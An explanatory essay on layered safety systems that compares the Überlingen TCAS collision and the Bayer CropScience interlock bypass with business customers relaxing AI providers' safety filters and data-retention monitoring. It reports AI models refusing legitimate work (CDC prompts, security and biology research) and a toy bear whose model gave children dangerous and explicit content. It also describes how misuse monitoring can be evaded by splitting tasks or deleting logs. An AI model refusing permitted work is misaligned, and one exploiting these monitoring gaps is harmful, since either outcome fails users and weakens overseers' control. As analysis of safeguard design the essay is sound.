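| Descends, as the controller ordered | Descends, as TCAS commanded | Collision |

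TCAS could reverse its commands if a crew flew the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the direction of the new commands. These two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and stayed less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse its commands. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have triggered a reversal, and Eurocontrol found that it would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new command.

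### What the controller could not see

The controller depended on the pilots to tell him by radio what TCAS had commanded, because nobody had activated the equipment's automatic link to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported their command 23 seconds after receiving it. The copilot had gone to the lavatory, the captain was flying alone, and the controller's exchange with the Tupolev was occupying the frequency. When the crew made the report, both pilots spoke at once, and an Airbus called on another frequency at the same moment. The controller had already turned to the Airbus, thinking he had solved the problem. His radar updated every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing descending until 8 seconds before the collision.

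An automatic message showing the TCAS commands on the controller's screen could have made a difference. Judging from the recorded updates, the screen refreshed about 4 seconds after the commands and 3 seconds before he repeated his order, which ended the Tupolev crew's discussion. ICAO rules already barred controllers from altering an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, so seeing the commands would have given him a reason not to repeat the order.

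Several of the protections meant to help him notice the conflict earlier were missing or ineffective:

- The second controller was resting in a lounge. Management had tolerated this on quiet nights for years.
- Technicians were reorganising the airspace sectors and had put the radar into a fallback mode, which turned off the visual conflict alert. It would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know it was off.
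- The direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres were off for the same work, and the backup telephone system had a fault. An alert in Karlsruhe showed the conflict about two minutes before the collision, and controllers there tried eleven times to call Zurich.
- A separate audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it.

The only compensating measure was to raise the minimum distance between aircraft at the same height from 5 to 7 nautical miles. This depended on the same controller, who was now handling two screens, two radio frequencies and a late arrival at another airport. Zurich's written conditions for operating with one controller required the radar and communications to be working properly and the visual alert to be on. They appear in the appendices to the BFU's report, which open with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200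 and TU154M according to radardata*. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, argued in a dissenting statement that management should have compared the planned work with these conditions. That seems right, since a simple checklist would have kept the second controller in the room.

These gaps explain why the controller was late, but even his late order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also instructed the Boeing's crew to descend.

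Russia disputed the blame placed on the Tupolev's crew, arguing in the same appendices that they could not climb because the controller had told them of traffic above, at 36,000 feet. He had also told them the Boeing was on their right when it was on their left. But he gave this information about 16 seconds after the first TCAS climb command, so it may explain why the crew kept descending but not why they disregarded TCAS at first.

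### Which command should have prevailed

The documents in force did not agree on what a pilot should do, as the BFU found when it compared them.

| Document | Position on TCAS commands |
|---|---|
| ICAO rules of the air | Pilots may depart from right-of-way rules to follow TCAS, with no clear duty to do so |
| ICAO flight procedures | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority to choose how to avoid traffic |
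| ICAO technical standards | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS command |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, yet pilots must follow it even against a controller's clearance |
| Tupolev flight manual | Controllers' instructions are among the most important means of avoiding collisions, yet pilots must not manoeuvre against TCAS |
| Boeing operator's manual | Pilots must follow TCAS immediately and never manoeuvre against it |
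| European regulators' training leaflet | Pilots should follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicts with it (not binding on either operator) |

The Tupolev manual had a rule for conflicts between two of the aircraft's own safety devices, ranking a warning of approaching ground above a TCAS command. It gave no equally clear rule for conflicts between TCAS and a controller. Unlike the Boeing's crew, the Tupolev's crew had also never practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator.

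### The warning from Japan

Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had nearly collided in the same way near the city of Yaizu. A controller meant to order a DC-10 to descend but gave the order to a Boeing 747 instead, according to the Aviation Safety Network. TCAS then commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew followed TCAS, but the 747's crew kept descending. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* credits a last-moment manoeuvre by the 747's crew with preventing a collision. The manoeuvre injured 100 people on board.

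The conflict was public knowledge well before Überlingen, since FlightGlobal (2001) described how the two crews had followed different orders. But Japan's investigators did not publish their report until July 2002, the month of the German collision. Fullbrook (2002) reported that they wanted ICAO to give TCAS commands precedence over controllers' instructions. It was clear before the full investigation ended that the rules had to say which order pilots should follow, and an interim instruction could have gone out in 2001.

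### The priority rule, and how often pilots follow it

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS command even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS priority over air traffic control, according to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*.

TCAS is the better choice in the last half-minute because the computers on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions. A controller who notices the danger late may instruct only one aircraft and cannot know what the other is about to do. The rule of following TCAS over the controller works only if both crews obey it, because a pilot who overrides TCAS also defeats the other aircraft's manoeuvre.

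Many pilots still do not comply. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) checked pilots' responses for Eurocontrol, using a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The sample contained 1,176 TCAS commands that lasted more than eight seconds, according to a summary of the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*. FlightGlobal reported the results for the first command, measured after eight seconds:

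- Pilots followed 38% correctly.
- They did not follow nearly 24%.
- They flew in the opposite direction in 33%.

Pilots correctly followed at most 30% of plain "climb" and "descend" commands, however long the commands lasted. Michalski and Drozdowski also found that every day some aircraft flew with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that warns of traffic but gives no commands.

Radar data can make pilots seem less compliant than they are. HindSight (2020), a safety magazine, cautions that the recordings can lag by up to three seconds and show the wrong vertical speed. The analysts therefore also tried a more lenient method for cases that required a large change in vertical speed. Eurocontrol acknowledged that the study could not directly show whether non-compliance made flying less safe. In most of these encounters, the aircraft would probably have missed each other anyway. Still, measurement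 error is unlikely to explain why a third of responses went the wrong way, and an analyst could not assign TCAS a low probability of failure on demand just because the rule requires pilots to obey it.

Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of TCAS commands in crowded airspace and another that helps crews follow them. When the autopilot is on, the second function flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself. This removes the delay and the argument in the cockpit, although the pilots can still take over.

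Controllers also know more about TCAS commands now, because transponders send the details to ground radar. Eurocontrol's study relied on this data. A controller sees it only if the control centre displays it.

### When a second layer adds danger

The usual product of failure probabilities leaves out the case in which both layers work and their commands cancel out. Suppose each layer fails independently with probability p. When both act, they clash harmfully with probability c. The chance of harm is then:

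harm = p² + (1−p)² × c

One layer alone fails with probability p, so adding a second improves safety only if c, the rate at which the layers clash when both act, is less than p/(1−p). If each layer fails 10% of the time, the second improves safety unless they clash in more than about 11% of the cases where both act. If each fails 1% of the time, a clash rate of just over 1% cancels the benefit, so more reliable layers need a better rule for deciding which one takes priority.

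In aviation, c is usually small because a controller who acts early enough removes the conflict before TCAS issues any command. At Überlingen, according to the BFU, the controller's order came a minute too late to keep the required separation, so it came within seconds of the TCAS commands.

Designers can reduce c further without making the layers less independent. They can decide in advance which layer takes priority, train people to follow that rule, and show each party what the other layer has commanded. For example, TCAS can report its commands to a controller and still detect danger without help from the ground.

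### Where the comparison with AI stops

An AI filter usually blocks an output rather than commanding a manoeuvre. If a developer's filter allows an answer and a deployer's filter blocks it, the user gets no answer. Any layer can veto, so the priority rule is built in, and the usual downside is a needless refusal. Pilots at 36,000 feet can't resolve conflicting orders this way because they can't stop the aircraft.

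The comparison is closer when a refusal can itself cause harm. A developer might train a model to give crisis contacts to a suicidal user, while a deployer's filter blocks any answer that mentions suicide. Each safeguard would work as designed, and the user would get no help. AI agents can face the same problem if one control halts a database change halfway through while another orders the agent to undo it. In such cases, the developer and deployer need to agree beforehand which command takes priority, and each needs to know when the other's safeguard has acted.

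## The 2008 Bayer CropScience explosion: interlocks bypassed to start a plant

On 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at a pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two Bayer CropScience employees. Operators had bypassed an interlock, an automatic control that blocks a step until conditions are safe for it. The interlock got in the way of start-up because the plant's heater could not reach the required temperature, so some operators bypassed it routinely.

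The fullest account is *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the final report of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine anyone.

### What the interlocks were for

The unit made methomyl, an insecticide. Recovering the solvents left a waste liquid that normally contained up to 22% methomyl. Bayer fed this liquid into the residue treater, a 4,500-gallon vessel of hot solvent, where the methomyl broke down until its concentration was about 0.5%. Bayer then burned the liquid as boiler fuel.

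Methomyl gives off heat and gas as it breaks down. At 135 °C it broke down soon after entering the vessel, so little was present at any moment, and the solvent absorbed the heat. In a cold vessel, methomyl would accumulate. If the mixture then warmed up, a large amount would break down at once, and the heat would speed up the reaction.

The procedure therefore required operators to fill about 30% of the vessel with clean solvent, then circulate and heat it before letting any waste in. Three interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot enough, the pressure was low enough and the liquid was circulating.

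The CSB considered the temperature and flow interlocks the most important layer, and the other protections were weak. The pressure-relief system could handle a methomyl concentration of 1% or 2%, and the original designers had concluded that no relief system could save the vessel if the concentration exceeded the design limit. The relief system was not an independent layer, because it could work only if the interlocks had already kept the concentration down. Laboratory samples took more than an hour to analyse, and the procedure did not require anyone to test the waste going into the vessel.

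### A heater that could not meet the condition

The vessel's original minimum temperature was 85 °C. Early runs left too much methomyl in the waste, so engineers raised the minimum to 135 °C and added a heater. Operators told the CSB that the heater reached only about 130 °C, which meant they could not start the plant without bypassing the minimum-temperature interlock.

Some operators bypassed the temperature interlock and opened the feed valve by hand when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target. The methomyl's own heat then raised the temperature the rest of the way. This had worked before without an explosion, and it became a habit.

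The bypass removed the whole temperature check, so the valve would open even on a vessel that was 70 degrees too cold. The workaround probably seemed sensible because the vessel was full of hot solvent and only a few degrees below the minimum. If engineers had confirmed that a slightly lower minimum was safe, they could have changed the setting, and the interlock would still have stopped a cold start. A stronger heater would have removed the need for a workaround.

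Bayer's hazard analysis team missed the problem in 2005 because it assumed that the interlocks were always on. The team concluded that the temperature interlock would "function as intended" and that the vessel needed no further protection. It noticed that operators could alter alarm settings and make unauthorised changes to the control system, but did not recommend restricting their access.

A rough calculation shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose a production run lasts 100 days, the interlock fails 1% of the time when it is on, and operators bypass it on the first day of every second run. The interlock's average probability of failure on demand is then about 1.5% over all days, but about 50% on the first day of a run, more than thirty times higher. The first day is also when the vessel is most likely to be cold. An analyst who averages a layer's downtime over the year will badly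 underestimate the risk if people switch the layer off when the danger is greatest.

### The start-up

In the summer of 2008, Bayer replaced the vessel and installed a new computer control system. Staff began restarting the unit in late August, before they had finished checking the equipment. A missing valve and a broken valve upset the solvent mixture, so the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of crystallizing.

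When operators opened a centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the unit had made no methomyl. Laboratory samples showed up to eight times the permitted concentration, but the start-up team did not act on the results. The waste eventually contained as much as 40% methomyl. The dissolved methomyl also raised the liquid level in the centrifuges, which tripped another interlock. Operators blamed the new control system and bypassed that interlock too, although it was reacting to a real fault.

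At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator opened the feed valve and waste began flowing into a nearly empty, unheated vessel. Staff had skipped the solvent filling and heating, and could not later explain who had decided to go ahead without them. Two interlocks should have kept the valve shut:

- Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, as some were used to doing.
- A contractor had bypassed the flow interlock while installing the control system, and nobody had switched it back on.

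The night shift did not tell the day shift that the vessel was in use, so the day shift did not take the required sample. When an operator started the circulation pump at 6:14 p.m., the liquid was between 60 and 65 °C. The chemical reaction then heated the liquid, while the heater's steam valve was shut. Because the temperature rose much as it would in a normal start-up, the control-room operator believed that the heater was working.

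A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The control-room operator suspected a blocked vent, a common fault, and asked two colleagues to check. The vessel exploded at 10:33 as they approached. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Eight other people reported symptoms of possible chemical exposure, and the authorities told about 40,000 residents to stay indoors for about three hours.

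Debris struck the shield around a tank of methyl isocyanate about 70 feet away but did not damage the tank. A leak of the same chemical had killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

### What the Board said about management

Bayer owned all the layers, but the people who relied on the interlocks did not decide when to bypass them. The CSB criticised management for how it organised and supervised the work. Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer had removed the unit's first-line supervisors and put the operators in self-directed teams. One of these teams decided to start the unit before it was ready. The technical adviser assigned to help them had already gone home for the day when the explosion happened.

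Operators did not have the password needed to bypass a safety interlock, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could override troublesome safeguards at start-up. Management had set no deadline for the restart, though stocks of methomyl were running low and demand was high for another pesticide made from it. Many operators were working 60 to 70 hours a week, although the CSB could not determine whether fatigue affected their decisions.

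CSB gave conflicting accounts of what managers knew. In April 2009 its chairman, John Bresland, told a congressional committee that the bypassing was longstanding and that Bayer's managers and engineers knew about it (CSB news release, 2009). Two days later, in its preliminary findings, CSB (2009) called the workaround a "normalized practice" and said that Bayer had never put it through a formal safety review. But the final report found that management was too far removed from daily operations to know that some operators bypassed the interlocks. Yet in the news release that accompanied that report, CSB's investigations manager said that earlier bypasses had happened "with managers' knowledge" (CSB, 2011).

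Perhaps only some managers knew that interlocks were being bypassed. They allowed this although nobody had formally assessed the risks, and the other managers had no reliable way of finding out which interlocks were off.

An earlier explosion at the same unit, in 1993 under a previous owner, killed one worker. The investigators recommended revising the interlock bypass procedures to cover temporary bypasses during start-up. In 2008, Bayer's operators were still bypassing interlocks at start-up without effective control.

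### The elements of a managed bypass

Process plants cannot ban bypasses, because people need them to test and repair safety devices, and because some devices would otherwise block every normal start-up. A low-pressure trip, for example, would shut down a system that has not yet built up pressure. The rules are therefore meant to make each bypass deliberate, short and visible.

The main international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants is IEC 61511. British inspectors treat it as good practice, according to HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive. Its main requirements for bypasses, as quoted by Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, are:

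- Designers must minimise the need to bypass the system while hazards are present.
- Locks or passwords, backed by management controls, must prevent unauthorised bypasses.
- Operators must know how long a bypass may last and what to do before, during and at the end of it.
- A plant may keep running with a device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough.

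Elliott works for Schneider Electric, which sells software for managing bypasses, but these requirements come from the standard itself. It also suggests that companies consider enforcing time limits automatically and capping the number of bypasses active at once.

US offshore law is more specific about when a bypass is acceptable. eCFR's *§ 250.869 General platform operations* allows one only for start-up, maintenance or testing, and only on the minimum number of devices. Staff must flag each bypassed device and do its monitoring themselves. A similar rule at Institute would still have let operators bypass the temperature interlock at start-up, but it would have required someone to watch the temperature.

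The table combines these requirements with common industry practice. The same elements would suit an AI filter that a customer can switch off.

| Element | What it prevents | What went wrong at Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation by someone other than the person doing the job | Someone under pressure to finish deciding alone that the risk is acceptable | Supervisors left themselves logged in, so operators could approve their own bypasses |
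| Time limit | A temporary bypass becoming permanent because everyone forgets it | The contractor's bypass remained after the installation work |
| Visible alarm or indicator | People relying on a layer that is off | Emergency staff relied on a toxic-gas monitor without knowing that it was out of service |
| Compensating measure | A period with no protection against the hazard | Staff also skipped the samples that might have revealed the danger |
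| Log | The next shift not knowing, and managers not noticing repeated bypasses | The operators' log did not mention the skipped solvent filling and heating |
| Test on restoration | Everyone believing that a layer works again when it does not | The safety review before start-up did not confirm that the interlocks were on |
| Redesign when bypasses recur | Staff having to choose repeatedly between the safeguard and the work | The heater remained too weak |

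Authorisation works best when the approver understands the hazard and will not be blamed for a delay. IEC 61511 requires companies to control who can bypass a device, but they still have to decide who that should be. An approver who refuses a bypass also needs a practical alternative to offer. At Institute, a manager who refused every bypass without replacing the heater would have stopped production and probably come under pressure to give in.

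A compensating measure has to cover the same hazard as the missing layer without relying on whatever has already gone wrong. The wider aircraft spacing at Zurich did not meet this requirement. At Institute, a second person could have checked the vessel's solvent level and temperature before anyone opened the valve. That would have been slower and less reliable than an interlock, which is one reason to limit how long a bypass lasts.

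A restored interlock needs a test because removing a bypass in the software does not prove that the sensor and valve work. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, recommends a management system to ensure that staff remove a bypass once the reason for it has ended, and a check that they have done so.

### How well companies follow the rules

Direct evidence is scarce, but a recent inspection suggests that written rules often fail in practice. BSEE (2025), the US offshore safety regulator, examined five production platforms, each run by a different company. It found several problems:

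- Companies had policies for tagging and tracking bypasses, but staff did not record them adequately.
- Operators commonly used a type of bypass that switched off more than they needed. To start a system at low pressure, they could disable its high-pressure protection as well.
- One company allowed some bypasses to last 12 hours after only a conversation with the control-room operator and the platform's manager.
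- Several companies' procedures required audits of bypasses, but inspectors did not receive any such audits for these platforms.
- On one platform, the entire safety system was off during production. A project team had bypassed groups of devices for construction work, and nobody reversed the changes before the restart.

The last failure closely resembles the contractor's forgotten bypass at Institute seventeen years earlier. Five platforms are too few to estimate an industry-wide rate, and they may not be typical because BSEE chose them for a risk-based inspection.

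The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) compared ten of its own cases and found problems with operating procedures in six. In all six, staff had departed from the procedures to get the job done. At BP's Texas City refinery, as at Bayer's plant in Institute, the hazard analysis had not considered what would happen if safety devices were bypassed or broken. The CSB investigates only after something has gone wrong, so these cases cannot show how often companies follow the rules successfully.

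### Can paperwork hide a permanent bypass?

One objection to these rules is that they can make a permanent bypass look managed. If a supervisor renews a 12-hour permit twice a day for a year, every form may be in order even though the layer has been off the whole time. Managers may even worry less about this bypass than about an unofficial workaround, because somebody has signed for it.

Bayer's records show that the concern is realistic. Before the restart, a review team completed an eight-page safety checklist and marked some unfinished items as done. The team answered "yes" to whether the operating procedures covered the changes, although nobody had updated the procedures for the new control system.

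Bayer had also introduced software to track safety recommendations after the federal workplace regulator, OSHA, cited the company for having no such system. Three weeks before the explosion, an internal memo still listed 48 open items. Bayer had certified to OSHA that it had corrected earlier violations, but OSHA and the CSB later found some of the corrections inadequate.

The solution is to check bypass records against the equipment and count renewals as one continuous bypass. BSEE recommends that control screens display every bypassed device, that logs record when and why each bypass began and ended, and that companies check that they follow their own procedures. If the control system creates the log automatically, it records a bypass even when staff don't fill in a form. An auditor can then add up the bypass hours and see which devices staff bypass repeatedly.

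Good records help only if someone acts on them. CSB found that managers at both Texas City and Institute had not effectively reviewed the available computer records of departures from procedure. It recommended that Bayer's future hazard analyses specifically examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing safeguards.

A company could also limit how many times a unit can start up with the same bypass. For example, a third such start-up could require a senior manager to either fund a repair or stop the unit. At Institute, such a rule would have forced a decision about the heater.

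## Safety filters that business customers can change or switch off

A company that rents an AI model can often relax a safety filter by picking another option from a menu, whereas bypassing an interlock at Institute took a supervisor's password. Sellers offer this as a feature, and customers have good reasons to want it. A filter that blocks descriptions of violence gets in the way of a hospital that treats assault victims, and the developer can't set one default that suits every customer.

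Most business customers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests. Sometimes a cloud provider runs this API instead of the model's developer. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and Amazon offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service. This third organisation may then run safety layers that the developer would otherwise run.

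### What customers can change

The table compares five services. It draws on Google's *Safety settings*, Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* from AWS (Amazon's cloud division), OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, Anthropic's *Covered Models* and related documentation from the same companies.

| Service | Default | Any customer can change | Needs approval | Stays in place |
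|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini API | Adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later models | All five adjustable filters | No approval step for those filters | Built-in protections against the most severe harms |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Blocks violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium or high severity | Severity thresholds; jailbreak and copyright checks | Turning a content filter off; ending human review of stored prompts | Automated abuse review may continue |
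| Amazon Bedrock | Model's safety training and Amazon's abuse detection | Bedrock Guardrails, which the customer sets up | Exceptions to some of the model developer's usage rules | Some usage rules allow no exceptions |
| OpenAI API | Automated checks on biology and cyber requests; abuse logs kept for up to 30 days | Whether to use OpenAI's free moderation tool | Less restricted access for life sciences and security; keeping content out of the logs | Scans of uploaded images for child abuse material |
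| Anthropic API | Real-time classifiers; data kept for at least 30 days on the strongest models | The deployer's own instructions and filters | Wider access for security work; temporary exemption from data retention | Usage policy and enforcement, even without data retention |

Google makes most of its filtering optional. Customers can adjust the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards) in the request. Google says these filters are off by default because of the model's "inherent safety". Separate protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons are always on, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

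Better safety training reduces the need for a filter. In the earlier example of 1,000 dangerous requests, two layers with 10% miss rates and a β of 0.3 let about 35 through. If training alone cut the model's miss rate to 3%, only 30 would get through without a filter. But switching the filter back on would cut that to about 11, if 30% of the model's misses still came from a cause that also defeats the filter. The filter is still worth having unless its false alarms do more harm than the 19 requests it stops would have done.

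The thresholds also mean different things on different services. Google's filters act on the probability that content is unsafe, and Microsoft's act on its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the latter describes something worse. A Gemini customer who blocks only high-probability content therefore keeps protection against the most obvious cases, which may not be the most harmful.

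On Azure, any customer can raise the threshold so that the filter blocks only high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch a filter off or have it label content without blocking it. Only customers who are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply. This excludes many small deployers, but they can still turn off the jailbreak detector without approval. A separate detector for hostile instructions hidden in documents is off until the customer turns it on.

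OpenAI does not offer similar filter options for its own API. It recommends that deployers use its moderation tool or build their own filter, so a deployer that does neither has no general content filter beyond what OpenAI runs for itself. OpenAI says that if a customer repeatedly sends high-risk biology or chemistry requests, it returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the customer's access to the model.

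A deployer can attach a coded identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole company. The identifiers are optional, and a blocked person can come back under a new account unless the deployer prevents it.

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow some absolute prohibitions, called "hard constraints". It also runs classifiers, small models that detect dangerous requests as they arrive. Customers cannot switch these off, but security professionals can apply to a verification programme for wider access. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in that programme, except organisations that already have a retention exemption for its strongest models. This requirement is a sensible way to compensate for fewer blocks, because it allows closer monitoring.

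### Settings that cancel other settings

When a deployer has several teams, one team's settings can undo another's. In Microsoft Foundry, the platform that includes Azure OpenAI, a team can assign one set of filters to a model and a different set to an agent built on it. Microsoft warns that the agent's set then completely replaces the model's. If the agent's set has no control on tool calls (the commands an agent sends to other software), those calls go unchecked, even if the model's set has one. If the platform applied both sets and let the stricter one prevail, the team that secured the model would not have to trust every team that builds on it.

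Software can also override a model's filter configuration for a single Azure request by naming a different configuration in that request. This is convenient for a company with several kinds of work, but an administrator who looks only at the model's settings could see a strict filter while some requests go through a relaxed one.

Confusing labels are a simpler hazard. In Microsoft's overview of these filters, the "Low" setting flags content of low severity and above and is described as the least restrictive, while "High" flags only the most severe content and is described as the most restrictive. Those descriptions look reversed, since a filter that flags more content restricts more, and Microsoft's guide to configuring the filters calls the low setting the strictest. An administrator who trusts the overview and picks "High" to tighten the violence filter would loosen it. Sending a few test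 sentences of known severity after each change would reveal the mistake in minutes.

### Why deployers relax filters

A filter checks text, and the same text can come from a criminal or from someone whose job is to deal with crime. AWS says that police analysts reading threats, healthcare providers handling notes from crisis interventions, and moderators reviewing users' reports may have requests refused. The refusals can come from the model's training or from the platform, so relaxing one filter may not help. AWS recommends first checking whether the model developer's rules permit the work, then testing several models on representative data.

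Security work has the same difficulty because finding a weakness looks much like preparing to exploit it. Anthropic lets all users review code for weaknesses and find flaws in their own software, but warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an attack works. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company is still calibrating its safeguards, which may flag legitimate defensive work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being blocked after asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, about new configuration options for git hooks. These scripts run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code.

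A biology researcher complained in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, that the limits affected half of their work and that only institutions, not individuals, could apply for special access. If that is right, a legitimate user may have no approved way to get past a filter that blocks their work by mistake, much like the operator at Institute whose heater was too weak.

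Neither anecdote gives a false-alarm rate, and the companies publish little data on it. The nearest figure is for Anthropic's Fable 5, which passes blocked cyber, biology and chemistry requests to an older model instead of refusing them. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. That figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with false alarms must be lower. It is also an average over all customers, most of whom never mention pathogens, so a laboratory that often discusses them could have requests rerouted in most of its sessions without changing the average much.

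A deployer therefore has to measure the rate on its own work. AWS suggests recording how often a model completes the task, which subjects trigger refusals, and whether small changes in wording alter the result. The deployer also needs a test set of dangerous requests, because a set of legitimate police reports will show that the relaxed filter blocks fewer of them, but not how many more dangerous requests it now misses.

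Developers can reduce the pressure to switch a filter off by making false alarms less disruptive. For example, they can pass a flagged request to an older model, so the customer still gets an answer. OpenAI sometimes delays a response while it runs another check, and its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that seeing a notice about this does not mean a user has broken the rules. A delay of a few seconds gives a deployer much less reason to seek an exemption than a refusal does.

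### The CDC's refused prompts

In 2025 Claude mistakenly refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of one built for government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the incident because government lawyers cited it in a dispute over military use of Claude.

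The commercial version came with safety training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. The ordinary work of an agency that studies dangerous diseases could plausibly conflict with any of these.

Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and the outside companies to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. In the record, Anthropic describes the issue slightly more cautiously, as "almost resolved".

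The court's account of the incident doesn't identify the layer that refused the prompts or explain the fix. This matters because a filter exception for one verified customer leaves everyone else's protection unchanged, while retraining the shared model to answer more questions about disease would change it for everyone. Still, unlike the Institute's operators, who never had such help with their interlock, the agency got its complaint to the company that controlled the safeguard, and that company adjusted it for a known user with a known purpose.

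### Customer privacy and the developer's monitoring

Misuse monitoring needs days or weeks of traffic, so the developer usually stores what customers send. The law may bar a bank or hospital from allowing this, so the main providers let some customers opt out of storage.

OpenAI keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their prompts and responses excluded from the logs, an arrangement OpenAI calls Modified Abuse Monitoring. A stricter version, Zero Data Retention, also restricts storage elsewhere in the service. Under both, OpenAI still keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse so that a person can review them. Customers with either exemption become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

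Azure divides the roles differently. Microsoft does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI, so OpenAI depends on Microsoft to notice misuse of the model. If Microsoft exempts a customer, it stops storing that customer's prompts for human review. Automated systems may still check prompts as they arrive, and Microsoft may limit the customer's access if those systems find serious abuse. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review. An exempt customer can confirm the exemption by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false", which is easier than checking most of the bypasses in the earlier cases.

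A developer can still do some monitoring without storing prompts, by keeping a count of each customer's suspicious requests. Suppose 2% of a normal customer's requests look slightly suspicious, compared with 20% of an abuser's. One such request proves little, but in 50 requests the normal customer would produce about one suspicious request and the abuser about ten. OpenAI limits access for zero-retention customers who pass certain thresholds of suspicious cyber activity, and also blocks individual requests from them, which partly compensates for the missing logs.

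A count is less useful when every request looks harmless. An attacker can split a task into innocent pieces and send them from several accounts, so that the task can be recognised only by comparing the pieces. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason the company made 30-day retention compulsory, starting with Fable 5 in June 2026. The customer may also be the victim of the activity that monitoring is meant to find. The same post mentions thefts of business customers' login details, which are hard to detect without looking for unusual traffic.

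Many customers accepted the reasoning but could not accept the policy, because adding a company that holds sensitive data can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts, and some rules restrict who may read legal or medical material. OpenAI saw an opportunity to compete, and in August 2026 it announced that it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's requirement in its headline.

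The two companies have since arrived at similar designs, in which the customer can keep the data on infrastructure it controls and the developer's automated systems analyse it there. They differ in who receives the result:

- **OpenAI's Private Safety Processing** gives the customer the full alert and tells OpenAI the type and severity of the activity, without the text. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains.
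- **Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards** sends flags directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic's employees need not review anything.

Sending the flag to the customer works well against an outsider with a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch the intruder and knows its own staff. It works badly when the customer is misusing the model or the person who receives the flag is involved. OpenAI's design keeps monitoring more independent in those cases, because a second organisation learns that something happened. If Anthropic receives no similar signal, its monitoring becomes another layer that the customer controls.

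Both designs also depend on data the customer controls. A customer that deletes its logs, or whose storage fails, could disable the developer's monitoring without changing the monitoring software. The developer can guard against this by treating missing data as an alarm and restricting access until the data returns.

Both companies attach conditions to their exemptions. OpenAI can withdraw a model from a customer's zero-retention arrangement after written notice, including when it needs to investigate severe risks. Anthropic is letting eligible customers use its Fable models without retention until the new system is ready, but it can change or end this arrangement if someone misuses it. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers apply throughout. An exemption that the developer can revoke, and that leaves another layer running, is much closer to a managed bypass than one the customer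 keeps permanently.

### The Kumma bear

Sometimes a safety layer is missing because the developer and the deployer each assume the other has supplied it. For its November 2025 report on dangerous toys, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US consumer group PIRG tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear from FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. PIRG found that the bear would tell users where to find dangerous household objects such as matches and knives, and would discuss sexual practices in explicit detail.

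FoloToy withdrew the Kumma bear from sale and began a safety review. OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended the toymaker for violating its policies. Later that month FoloToy put the bear back on sale after what the company described as a week of testing and work on its safeguards.

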